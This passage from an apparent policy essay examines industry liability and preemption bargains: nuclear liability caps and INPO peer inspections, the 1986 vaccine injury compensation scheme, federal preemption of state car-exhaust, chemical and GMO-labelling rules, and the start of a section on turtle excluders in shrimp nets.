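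Shared premiums make the first problem worse for the plant's owner but give everyone else a reason to intervene. Suppose an accident does $10.5 billion of damage. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors split the other $10 billion:

$10 billion ÷ 95 = about $105 million for each reactor

A company that causes a nuclear accident pays the same amount per reactor as a careful company on the other side of the country, and bears about 1 percent of the damage. The other owners together pay $9.9 billion, so they have much more to gain from that company being careful than it does itself, at least in terms of damage to the public. Some writers have proposed a similar arrangement for AI companies.

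The owner still has reasons to be careful. The cap does not cover its own losses, which can be large. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion, many times what the public received in damages. Regulators can also close a plant that skimps on safety. Heyes accepts that regulation can replace liability but doubts that it removes all of an owner's discretion. In a lawsuit over Canada's cap, an economist testified that an internal memo showed the utility Ontario Hydro weighing the cost of safety measures and looking for cheaper alternatives, even though it was regulated. Heyes knew of little hard evidence on whether the cap has made plants less safe.

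Mutual policing also has weaknesses. An owner that inspects a rival's plant bears the whole cost but gets about one ninety-fifth of the benefit, so owners need an organisation to inspect for them. Owners must also be able to pay their share. Testimony to the United States Senate in 2002 questioned whether they could, after a decade in which utilities had sold reactors and reorganised their businesses.

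### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

During the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open. A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at another company's plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, where the operators recognised the problem in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Utilities responded to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

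About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other utilities. The team watches operators at work for about two weeks and then rates the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it has announced the ratings to the companies' chief executives at private annual meetings, so that the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers. The ratings also affect what owners pay the industry's mutual insurer to cover damage to their own plants.

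Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than 100 interviews to describe how this worked. Rees found that safety practices before Three Mile Island were appalling and credited INPO with much of the improvement that followed. The title refers to the companies' belief that a serious accident at any plant could lead the public to reject them all, which meant that even a well-run utility depended on the safety of the worst-run one.

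At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other companies worked much better once the government had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management privately for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the board of the utility that ran it, and the utility's top executives soon left.

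Price-Anderson probably deserves little credit for INPO's creation. When the utilities founded INPO, an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, and Three Mile Island had not cost the other owners even that. They had more to fear from stricter regulation and the closure of their own plants. The increase to $63 million in 1988 gave them a stronger financial reason to police one another, but INPO had been inspecting plants for years by then.

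Reactors became more reliable, with emergency shutdowns falling from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so INPO does not deserve all the credit, and outsiders cannot easily check its work because its reports are secret. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin lining to hold back the pressurised water. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years.

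## Vaccine makers and the 1986 compensation law

Vaccine makers, like the builders of nuclear plants, told Congress that lawsuits could drive them out of business. But vaccines were already in use, and most states required them before a child could start school. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a no-fault program, funded by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The manufacturers had wanted more protection from lawsuits than the Act gave them, and they disagreed with one another about the final bill. In 2011 the Supreme Court interpreted the Act in a way that gave them much of the additional protection they had wanted.

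### The whooping-cough lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits concerned DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Murray (1987), in *DTP Vaccine Related Injury*, cites an estimate by two federal scientists that whooping cough would kill 457 Americans a year without vaccination and 44 with it. The DTP of the time contained whole killed pertussis bacteria and often caused pain and fever. Some parents and doctors believed that in rare cases it also caused permanent brain damage, and a television documentary spread the fear. The supposed brain damage proved to be infantile epilepsy, an unrelated condition, according to a university handout, NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025), but juries in the early 1980s did not know that.

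Families filed one suit in 1978, 73 in 1984 and 255 in 1986. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a calculation that the 1984 suits claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times the value of that year's DTP sales. Families usually collected far less than they claimed. An Idaho jury awarded one family $1.2 million, and two manufacturers settled a Hawaii case for $4.3 million. But even payments of that size were hard to fund from sales of a product priced at $2.80 a dose, and insurers became reluctant to insure it.

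Three companies sold DTP commercially. By 1984 two, Wyeth and Connaught, had left the market. The third, Lederle, then had production problems, and in December the Centers for Disease Control advised doctors to delay booster shots so that babies could have their first three doses. The lawsuits were therefore only part of the cause of the shortage. Wyeth still made the vaccine and, according to the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet, sold it to Lederle at cost.

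Lederle's price reached $11.40 a dose in 1986. By that autumn Connaught again had a major share of the market, although Congress had not yet passed the compensation law. The manufacturers' warnings that they might stop production were credible, since two had already stopped, but Connaught's return suggests that a high enough price could also have kept some of them producing vaccine.

### What each side asked for

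Manufacturers had won protection from lawsuits once before. In 1976 they were unwilling to supply a swine flu vaccine for a national campaign until Congress made the government liable for most claims. The campaign ended within months, after reports that the vaccine could cause a nerve disorder, and people filed about 4,000 claims.

In September 1984 Lederle's president, Robert Johnson, told a House subcommittee that a single award could wipe out a year's income from vaccine sales. He wanted federal compensation to be the only remedy when nobody was at fault, and he wanted only the government to be able to sue a negligent manufacturer. He said that if costs were predictable, manufacturers might be able to pay for compensation themselves through their prices. Merck, the largest American vaccine maker, was willing to let families sue when they had evidence of negligence, according to the Pink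 Sheet.

The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted to keep children vaccinated and thought society should support the few injured by vaccines. Its 1983 proposal would have covered medical costs and lost income but not pain and suffering (National Academies, *Proposed Vaccine-Injury Compensation Systems*). Families could have chosen between this compensation and a lawsuit.

Dissatisfied Parents Together, a group founded by parents who believed DTP had injured their children, wanted compensation without giving up the right to sue. It also wanted doctors to warn parents about side effects, which its president said they often failed to do. The parents and the paediatricians backed a 1985 bill from Senator Paula Hawkins. Lederle, Connaught and Wyeth's parent company opposed it because it let families choose to go to court. Murray treats a rival bill from Representative Edward Madigan as the manufacturers'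 proposal. The Reagan administration wanted to limit damages without creating a compensation scheme.

| | Parents' bill | Manufacturers' bill | Administration's bill | 1986 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a claim | A federal court, without proof of fault | A panel of experts | The ordinary courts | A court official, without proof of fault |
| Can the family sue? | Yes, instead of claiming | After the panel, usually under the same cap | Yes | After a no-fault claim, on fewer grounds |
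| Limit on payment | None | $1 million, with at most $100,000 for pain and suffering | $100,000 beyond economic losses | $250,000 for pain and suffering |
| Who pays | A fund, mainly from a charge on vaccines | The manufacturer | Whoever loses the case | A fund, from a tax on vaccines |

Representative Henry Waxman drafted the compromise that became the Act. The parents and the paediatricians supported it, as did Merck, which lobbied heavily for it. Lederle neither supported it nor worked against it. A congressional source told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was "nobody's first choice" and almost everyone's second (*Pending Bill Would Compensate Victims*).

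Connaught opposed the bill, arguing that its DTP was safer than Lederle's and that it should not have to share the cost of injuries from Lederle's vaccine. Congressional staff found no evidence for the safety claim, but Connaught had identified a real weakness in the bill. The tax depended on the type of vaccine and not on the manufacturer, so a company with a safer DTP would pay the same as its competitor. Merck, whose main childhood vaccine protected against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), wanted the tax on each vaccine to be based on that vaccine's record of injuries, so that MMR buyers would not pay for injuries blamed on DTP.

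The White House threatened a veto, partly because it opposed any new tax. Waxman removed the tax to get the bill through the House, and Congress passed it in October 1986 as part of a larger health package. The package also let companies export drugs the FDA had not yet approved, which was the drug industry's top legislative priority. When Reagan signed it "with mixed feelings" (Reagan Library, 1986), the main industry association praised the export provisions and did not mention vaccines. The Act's passage is therefore weak evidence of the vaccine makers' own influence.

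The compensation scheme could not start until Congress funded it. Merck, Eli Lilly and other companies helped win Reagan's signature by agreeing to press for a delay in the first payments. According to the Pink Sheet, they also proposed that if the fund ran short, it should suspend or reduce payments instead of borrowing from the Treasury. That would have put the risk of a shortfall on injured children. In December 1987 Congress approved a tax of $4.56 on each dose of DTP and $4.44 on each dose of MMR, and the scheme opened in October 1988.

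### A claim from injury to payment

Suppose a baby receives DTaP, the milder vaccine that has since replaced DTP, and two days later develops encephalopathy, a serious disorder of the brain. A claim under the current rules would go as follows:

1. Within three years of the first symptoms, her parents file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. They claim against the federal health department and not the manufacturer. They must show that the effects lasted more than six months.
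2. The court consults the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must begin. Encephalopathy must begin within 72 hours of a pertussis vaccine. Hers began after 48, so the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can defeat the claim only by proving another cause.
3. A special master, a court official who hears vaccine cases without a jury, decides the claim or approves a settlement.
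4. The parents accept the award and give up the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and sue.

If her care will cost $2 million beyond what insurance pays, her lost earnings come to $1 million and her pain and suffering would be worth $500,000, the fund pays

$2 million + $1 million + $250,000 = $3.25 million

Under the manufacturers' bill she could have received at most $1 million. The administration's bill would have allowed $3.1 million, but only if her parents had won in court.

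If her symptoms had begun after five days, the presumption would not apply. Her parents would need a medical theory of how the vaccine caused the injury and evidence that it did so in her case. The fund would generally pay their lawyer even if they lost, as long as the claim was reasonable.

Families who reject the court's decision face limits when they sue a manufacturer. The manufacturer is not liable for "unavoidable" side effects if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. It has to warn only doctors, not parents. If it followed FDA rules, it generally does not owe punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant.

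In return, the parents won new safety requirements. Doctors must record each vaccine's manufacturer and lot number, give parents written information about its risks, and report certain reactions to the government. Manufacturers must report reactions too, but doctors and nurses do most of the daily work, so the requirements cost the companies fairly little.

### Prices, supply and payments

| | DTP price per dose | Tax | Total | New DTP lawsuits |
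|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $2.80 | None | $2.80 | 73 |
| 1986 | $11.40 | None | $11.40 | 255 |
| 1990 | $5.41 | $4.56 | $9.97 | Perhaps fewer than 25 |

The prices for 1986 and 1990 are Lederle's. The company's president told a federal commission in November 1990 that it had made every price cut because of the compensation scheme and the fall in lawsuits. He had reason to praise the scheme because he wanted the government to keep it well funded, but other evidence supports him. The Pink Sheet had earlier reported that Lederle was adding its own charge of $2.62 a dose on top of the tax and would not lower its prices until lawsuits declined. Connaught cut its price by 59 percent from 1987 and gave the same reason as Lederle. Merck said it had never added a specific charge for lawsuits to the price of MMR, which rose from $15.15 to $24.11, according to the Pink Sheet.

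Buyers saved little, because the tax replaced most of what Lederle had stopped charging. Families, insurers and public health programmes still paid more than three times the 1984 price, but they were now paying for compensation that injured children could collect more easily, rather than for a company's reserve against lawsuits.

The Act did not bring many manufacturers back. Lederle and Connaught sold DTP in 1986, and only Sanofi and GSK sell DTaP in the United States today. Wyeth, which by then owned Lederle, stopped making DTaP in 2001, and the country ran short of several childhood vaccines over the next two years. Protection from lawsuits could not solve production problems or make an old vaccine very profitable.

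The scheme has paid roughly $5 billion on about 12,300 claims since 1988, according to *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That averages about $400,000 a claim. Federal figures quoted in *Congress Gave Big Pharma Immunity. Vaccine Victims Got the Bill*, from Malone News, a newsletter hostile to the manufacturers, show that 49 percent of decided claims received payment. Payment does not establish that a vaccine caused an injury, because the government settles many claims without conceding that it did. More than half of claims now concern the injection itself, such as a needle placed too high in the shoulder, rather than the vaccine's contents.

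### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of receiving Lederle's DTP vaccine in 1992, when she was six months old, and was left permanently disabled. In 1995, a month before her parents filed their claim, the government removed her seizure disorder from the Vaccine Injury Table, so they had to prove that the vaccine caused her injuries. A special master ruled against them but awarded them $126,800 for legal costs, as Sonoran News reports. In 2005 they sued Wyeth, arguing that Lederle could have sold a safer vaccine.

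The case depended on what Congress meant by "unavoidable" side effects. In February 2011 the Supreme Court ruled for Wyeth by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Act mentions faulty preparation and inadequate warnings but not design, so nobody can sue over a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, thought a side effect was unavoidable only if no safer design was feasible.

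The ruling gave manufacturers close to what Johnson had asked for in 1984, which was more than some supporters of the Act had expected. In 1987 Murray thought a family could still win by showing that a manufacturer had failed to take due care, even if it had followed FDA rules. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, the National Vaccine Information Center, the parents' group under a new name, said it would have opposed any limit on liability in 1986 if it had foreseen the ruling.

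Sotomayor also warned that manufacturers would lose a reason to improve old vaccines. The FDA does not require a vaccine to have the safest possible design. Competition is also weak, because few companies make each vaccine and states require children to get it. The nuclear liability cap raises the same concern that limiting liability reduces the incentive to take care.

The history of DTP gives her argument some support. Japan switched in 1981 to an acellular vaccine, which contains only parts of the pertussis bacterium and causes fewer reactions. American babies did not get one until 1996. The Pink Sheet reported that campaigners in 1985 accused the industry of moving slowly and publicised a 1978 memo in which Johnson called a Russian pertussis vaccine one of the best.

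But much of that delay came before the Act, when families could still sue over design, and American companies introduced acellular vaccines after it. In 2000 the United States also replaced the oral polio vaccine, which caused a few cases of paralysis each year, with an injected one that cannot cause polio. Wyeth withdrew a new rotavirus vaccine in 1999 after the reporting system created under the Act revealed cases of bowel obstruction. Government advisers and regulators prompted many of these changes, which suggests that they can partly replace the pressure of lawsuits.

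This evidence doesn't show what would have happened if families could have kept suing over vaccine design. Courts disagreed about such suits until 2011, so there is no clear date for comparing outcomes before and after they ended. Juries might also have judged design poorly, because they see the injured child but not the children who would later catch the disease under a different design. Protection from the acellular vaccine fades faster, for example, which has contributed to the return of whooping cough.

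### Changes under Kennedy

In 2024, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group, endorsed a bill that would let people sue vaccine makers again. He became health secretary in 2025. Congress has not passed the bill, and the protection from lawsuits remains in place.

Kennedy can change much of the scheme without Congress. In January 2026 he removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises him on it, according to *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program* in The Defender, a publication of the group he founded. In 2025 he had suggested adding symptoms often associated with autism to the table, although research has repeatedly found no link between vaccines and autism. A group of lawyers later petitioned him to add other injuries. The Defender's *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table* explains that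 he must refer such a petition to the commission unless he finds it frivolous. He must then propose a change or give reasons for refusing.

In October 2026 Kennedy's department opened a clinic to study people who report vaccine injuries. From January 2027 Medicare will pay doctors extra for diagnosing and treating suspected reactions. Dorit Reiss, a law professor, suggests that some of Kennedy's actions may create better conditions for lawsuits, according to UA.News' *US prepares payments to doctors for vaccine side effects*.

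Covid vaccines fall under a separate scheme, which gives manufacturers broad immunity but has paid fewer than 1 percent of the Covid vaccine claims it has decided. Kennedy's department plans a table of injuries presumed to be caused by the vaccines for that scheme too. The MAHA Report's *HHS Secretary Kennedy Proposes New List of Covid Vaccine Injuries* says industry representatives objected, but the newsletter supports Kennedy, so it is not a reliable source on what manufacturers want.

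A longer table would cost manufacturers little at first, because awards are paid from a tax on vaccines, now 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. But if the table covered a condition as common as autism, claims could exhaust the fund, and Congress would have to raise the tax, find other money or reconsider the ban on lawsuits. Lawsuits would be the larger threat to manufacturers, as they were in 1984.

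### Why this is not a liability cap

Unlike the law that caps liability for nuclear accidents, the 1986 Act does not limit the total paid to all claimants. It limits what each person receives for pain and suffering but not for medical care. The Act also gave injured people a compensation program they could use immediately. Many of them would have lost in court, where they would have had to prove that the vaccine caused the injury and often that the manufacturer was at fault. People with strong evidence of a badly designed vaccine gave up the most, especially after 2011.

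Congress also knew much more about vaccines in 1986 than it had known about reactors in 1957. The DTP vaccine had been in use for decades, so officials could estimate how many deaths it prevented each year, and they had seen two of its three sellers leave the market.

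## National rules that displace state rules: cars in the 1960s and chemicals in 2016

Vaccine makers wanted Congress to protect them from juries, while carmakers in the 1960s and chemical companies in the 2010s wanted protection from state legislatures. The car and chemical industries had resisted stronger national regulation until states began to write their own rules, then accepted a national law, expecting it to preempt the state ones. Neither industry got as much preemption as it wanted. California kept the right to set stricter exhaust standards, and the 2016 chemicals law mostly displaces state restrictions one chemical at a time.

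### California's exhaust rules

Los Angeles began to suffer from smog in the 1940s. In the early 1950s, chemists traced much of it to car exhaust, which reacts in sunlight. The carmakers agreed to research the problem together and share their patents, so no company could gain an advantage by solving it first. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of having conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting that they had.

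To get around the delay, California created a board in 1960 to test control devices. Exhaust controls would become compulsory on new cars once the board had approved two devices, which gave other companies a reason to invent them. The carmakers had promised exhaust devices for their 1967 models, according to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*. In 1964 the board approved four devices from outside companies, which brought the deadline forward to the 1966 models. The carmakers were then able to meet it with their own equipment.

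The controls worked less well than California had hoped, so the state tightened its standards, as Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act* describes. By the mid-1960s, carmakers could therefore expect California to keep tightening them.

### Carmakers accept a national standard

The carmakers had publicly argued that exhaust was an urban problem that did not justify expensive national controls, according to *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*. California was still the only state with exhaust standards, but it was the largest car market, and other states, including New York, were considering their own.

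In April 1965 Senator Edmund Muskie took his subcommittee to Detroit to question the carmakers about a bill for national standards. By then they no longer opposed such standards in principle. They said they could meet California's limits nationally within a few years, and they wanted one federal standard instead of a different one in each state. The Johnson administration was briefly more reluctant than the industry. The University of Delaware Library recounts that an administration official alarmed a Californian pollution officer by telling the subcommittee that controls were premature. The official returned later that week to support the bill.

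The law Congress passed in October told the health department to set standards that took account of technology and cost. The department issued its first limits in March 1966, for 1968 models. These limits, based on California's, were 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide (Automobile and American Life (2019)). The carmakers had already done most of the engineering, and they could pass much of the equipment's cost on to buyers.

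In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), Elliott, Ackerman and Millian explained the car industry's change of position as a defence against inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. They made the same argument about soft coal producers, who faced state and local limits on sulphur. Environmental groups had little organisation in Washington in the mid-1960s, so two well-organised industries that had come to prefer federal rules explain the first important federal air pollution laws better than environmental lobbying does.

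The timing fits this account, but Muskie's bill was also gaining support, and the carmakers may have seen that they would lose. In either case, national rules were their second choice.

Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, offers a different explanation for federal environmental law. He argues that heavily industrialised states were already regulating their own pollution by about 1970, and that national minimum standards then protected them from competition with cleaner, less developed states that might have attracted their factories. This explains rules for factories better than rules for cars, because a factory owner can escape a state's rule by moving, but a carmaker has to meet California's standard on every new car it sells there, wherever it builds the car.

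### The California exemption

The 1965 law left open whether states could still set their own standards. When Congress took up air pollution again in 1967, carmakers wanted it to prohibit state standards and opposed an exemption for California. The Senate voted for the exemption. A House committee adopted an amendment from John Dingell of Michigan that would have left any stricter standards for California to federal officials. California's representatives from both parties campaigned against the amendment, and the full House restored the exemption.

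The Air Quality Act of 1967 barred states from setting emission standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the federal government has to grant the waiver unless certain disqualifying conditions apply, such as California not needing its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".

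In 1977 Congress allowed other states to copy California's standards, as long as they copied them exactly. New York did so for cars sold from 1993. The carmakers sued, and a state court upheld New York's decision in 1991 (Environmental Law Reporter's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States v. Jorling* (1991)). The industry therefore had to meet two standards, the federal one and California's, rather than a different one for each state.

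### What an industry will concede

Federal preemption can set a floor, which displaces only weaker state laws, or a ceiling, which displaces stricter ones too. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, use the name "defensive preemption theory" for the idea that industries seek a federal ceiling when state laws become costly and varied.

An invented example shows why the number of states matters. Suppose a company sells 10 million appliances a year. A state's rule adds $10 to the cost of each appliance sold there, and each special version costs another $20 million a year to design, test and stock. A national rule would apply to every appliance but require only one new version. The company prefers the national rule if

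(10 million × national cost per appliance) + $20 million < cost of the state laws

| State laws | Yearly cost to the company | Costliest national rule it would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| One state with 10 percent of sales | $30 million | $1 per appliance |
| Six states with 40 percent of sales and identical rules | $60 million | $4 per appliance |
| Six states with 40 percent of sales and six incompatible rules | $160 million | $14 per appliance |

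If one state passed a law, the company would accept only a weak national rule, but if six states passed incompatible laws, it would accept a national rule that cost more per appliance than any of the state laws.

All of this assumes that the national law is a ceiling, which state rules cannot exceed. If it were a floor that cost $5 per appliance to meet, the six states would keep their own rules and the company would save nothing. The company would also pay at least $30 million a year to comply in the other 44 states, so it would oppose the law.

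Companies also respond to laws they expect. Only California had exhaust standards in 1965, so the carmakers' fear of what other states would do probably mattered more than the laws already in force. They also gave up less than the company in the example, because they had to develop the equipment for California anyway.

DeShazo and Freeman applied the theory to climate change, arguing that state climate laws had led industry to seek uniform rules from Congress and environmentalists to seek broader coverage. They expected Congress to pass a law with tradable emission permits fairly soon. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Johnston says federal climate legislation failed because most states burned a lot of coal or gas and would have lost from it. State laws can therefore make an industry willing to negotiate a national law even if none is passed.

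### Why the old chemicals law failed

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over industrial chemicals but left about 62,000 existing ones on the market without review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and that the restriction was the least burdensome way to address that risk. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, and in 1991 a federal court struck down most of it for failing that test. The EPA did not restrict another existing chemical under the same provision for the next 25 years.

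The EPA also had difficulty finding out which chemicals were dangerous. It generally needed some evidence of risk or widespread exposure before it could order a company to run tests, and without tests it often had no evidence. By 2015 it had required testing of about 200 chemicals and restricted five. The EPA had 90 days to review a new chemical, and if it did nothing in that time, the manufacturer could start selling it.

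This suited chemical manufacturers as long as nobody else regulated them. But in the 2000s, states began to ban individual chemicals, such as certain flame retardants and bisphenol A (BPA), which was used in hard plastic baby bottles. California, Maine and Washington also passed broader laws on chemicals in consumer products. In 2008, the retailers Walmart and Toys "R" Us announced that they would stop selling baby bottles made with BPA, and in 2013 Walmart and Target adopted wider policies on chemicals in the products they sold.

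In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, called on Congress to modernise the 1976 law. It wanted national rules based on risk and hoped a more credible EPA would restore public confidence. A federal finding that a chemical was safe could override state bans and also reassure retailers, much as federal inspection had helped sell meat.

The council followed the same logic on a small scale with BPA. In 2011 it asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop allowing BPA in baby bottles. Manufacturers had already stopped using it in them, so a federal ban would cost them nothing and would remove a reason for more states to pass their own laws.

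### The 2016 bargain

The council supported a bipartisan bill in 2013 and its successors. In 2015 Hearst newspapers reported that one draft's metadata listed the council as the source, though the council and the bill's sponsor denied that the council had written the bill.

Preemption was by far the most contentious issue, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group that worked for a compromise. Some in the industry wanted to displace all state regulation of chemicals as soon as the law passed, while some opponents wanted no preemption at all. The House approved the final bill by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016.

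The EPA gained substantial new powers. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction, and it must judge whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. It can order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous. It must review existing chemicals by fixed deadlines and decide on every new chemical before the manufacturer can sell it. Companies pay fees that help fund this work.

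In return, the industry got preemption that depends on what the EPA does about each chemical.

| State action | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Restrictions imposed before 22 April 2016 | They remain in force |
| Action under a state law already in force on 31 August 2003, such as California's Proposition 65 on warnings | The state can continue to act, even against new chemicals |
| New restrictions while the EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical | Blocked from the day the EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation until it finishes or misses its deadline, about three years at most |
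| Other restrictions, once the EPA finds no unreasonable risk | Displaced from the date of the finding |
| Other restrictions, once the EPA restricts the chemical | Displaced from the date the federal rule takes effect |
| Reporting and disclosure rules, and most air, water and waste laws | Generally spared |

The law also preempts state rules only for the hazards and uses that the EPA examined (Justia, *2018 US Code*, 2018). If the agency studies a solvent only in paint stripper, a state can still restrict it in glue. States can apply for waivers, and the temporary block did not cover the first ten chemicals the EPA evaluated.

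The temporary block, which came from the Senate's version of the bill, was the hardest part for states to accept because it let the EPA stop them from acting before the agency had done anything to protect the public. The campaign group Toxic-Free Future, in its factsheet *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026), considers the limits on states excessive but accepts that they can still act on many, if not most, chemicals.

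### The chemicals law since 2016

The EPA has used its new powers slowly. By the end of 2024 it had completed rules on five of the first ten chemicals, including a ban on the one type of asbestos still imported. It had also issued rules on five long-lasting chemicals under a separate fast-track provision.

Manufacturers complain most about the reviews of new chemicals. The American Chemistry Council's *The Foundation Is Set* (2026) counts more than 444 chemicals awaiting review, about 92 percent of them past the 90-day deadline. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Richard Engler, a witness for a coalition of chemical companies, said vague wording in the 2016 law had led the EPA to find that the vast majority of new chemicals might pose an unreasonable risk (National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026)).

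Michal Freedhoff, who helped draft the law and later ran the EPA's chemicals office, emphasised a lack of staff. About a quarter of the agency's employees had left in the past year, according to Chemical Processing's *TSCA Reform Draft Sparks Senate Debate Over Chemical Safety, Innovation*. These departures make it harder to clear the queue, but they can't explain the delays of earlier years. Freedhoff also warned that a Republican draft bill would let some new chemicals skip review because they resembled existing ones, most of which the EPA had never reviewed.

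The industry still supports the 2016 law in principle but wants to change some of the terms it conceded. The council, whose slogan is "Improve, not reopen", supports renewing the fees, which pay for about a quarter of the programme. It has also welcomed House and Senate drafts that would make approvals faster and more predictable. AFPM, which represents fuel and petrochemical manufacturers, said in January 2026 that the law "could be better crafted".

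The industry has also had less uniformity than it hoped for. Maine in 2021 and Minnesota in 2023 passed laws to phase out most uses of PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals. The 2016 law allowed this because the EPA had not evaluated or restricted most of those uses. In *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, a lawyer's comparison of the two drafts, Marrapese (2026) notes that state restrictions keep multiplying and considers the Senate draft's neglect of preemption a conspicuous gap. Manufacturers who want fewer state bans therefore have some reason to want the EPA to act faster, even though its decisions may go against them.

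Congress postponed the amendments as the 2026 elections approached and extended EPA's authority to collect fees only until 11 December 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers. *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) said the outgoing Congress might still renew that authority but probably would not make larger changes.

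### Labels for genetically modified food

Five weeks after the chemicals law, Obama signed a national labelling law for genetically modified food that was weaker than the state law it replaced. Vermont had required packages to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering" from 1 July 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect only if other states joined them. Food manufacturers sued Vermont and sought a federal law that would have made labels voluntary, then accepted a compulsory national standard that lets companies replace the words with a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The standard also covers fewer foods than the state bills did, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Labeling Flying Pig Bacon and Not Much Else (For Now)* (2016). Many food companies said they backed it to avoid a patchwork of state laws (JD Supra). The national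 law displaced Vermont's immediately, years before any federal label was compulsory, but it eventually gave shoppers in most other states a label they had not had before.

### Is uniformity valuable in itself?

Companies that ask for preemption usually say that one national rule is better for everyone, and AI companies have made this argument against state AI laws. Untereiner (2007) told the Senate on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that preemption was good for the national economy. The argument has some merit, because if separate versions of a product cost more to make, buyers pay at least part of the difference.

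Small firms that sell nationally may benefit most from a single national rule. In the invented example, each extra version costs $20 million a year, or $2 for each of the large company's 10 million appliances. A competitor a tenth of its size would pay $20 per appliance. A large company that asks for a single national rule may therefore be lowering its rivals' costs. But a small firm that sells in only one state gains nothing from uniformity and may face a national rule where its state had none.

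The argument for uniformity also does not determine how strict the rule should be. Carmakers could have avoided separate versions in 1967 by building every car to California's standard, but they asked Congress to stop California from going further. A ceiling also prevents states from correcting a federal standard that proves too weak. Buzbee (2007) argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that reasons like this make floors and ceilings fundamentally different policies.

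Carmakers have disagreed about which standard to make uniform. By 2019 the states that followed California made up about a third of the American car market, according to & the West, a Stanford publication. When the Trump administration moved to revoke California's authority over greenhouse gases from cars, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California on a slightly relaxed standard that they could meet nationwide. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court.

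In 2025 the industry's main trade association supported Congress in revoking several of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. Congress used a procedure that the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had said did not apply to waivers (ESG Dive), and California sued.

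## Extending domestic rules to foreign competitors: shrimp fishing and bribery

A national law can protect a company from stricter state laws, but it usually doesn't bind competitors in other countries. A company that has fought a rule and lost may then have to compete with foreign firms that can ignore it. It can keep seeking repeal or campaign to have the rule imposed on its foreign competitors too. In 1989, American shrimpers campaigned to extend a rule protecting sea turtles to foreign shrimpers. American exporters disagreed for twenty years about whether to seek the repeal or the extension of a 1977 law against bribing foreign officials. The bribery law isn't a safety rule, but it is the clearest example of this choice.

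### Turtles in shrimp nets

Shrimp trawlers drag nets along the seabed, and sea turtles caught in them drown if they can't surface in time. Louisiana Sea Grant, a university programme that advises fishermen, reported a federal estimate of 4,005 turtles drowned each year in the Gulf of Mexico. A turtle excluder device is a grid with a trap door, fitted inside the net. Shrimp pass between the bars into the back of the net, while a turtle hits the bars and escapes through the door.

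In 1987 the federal government ordered shrimp boats to fit these devices. Shrimpers objected that shrimp would also escape through the door. Louisiana sued and lost, and its legislature barred state agents from enforcing the rule. In July 1989 shrimpers blockaded several Gulf ports, and the Secretary of Commerce briefly suspended the requirement.

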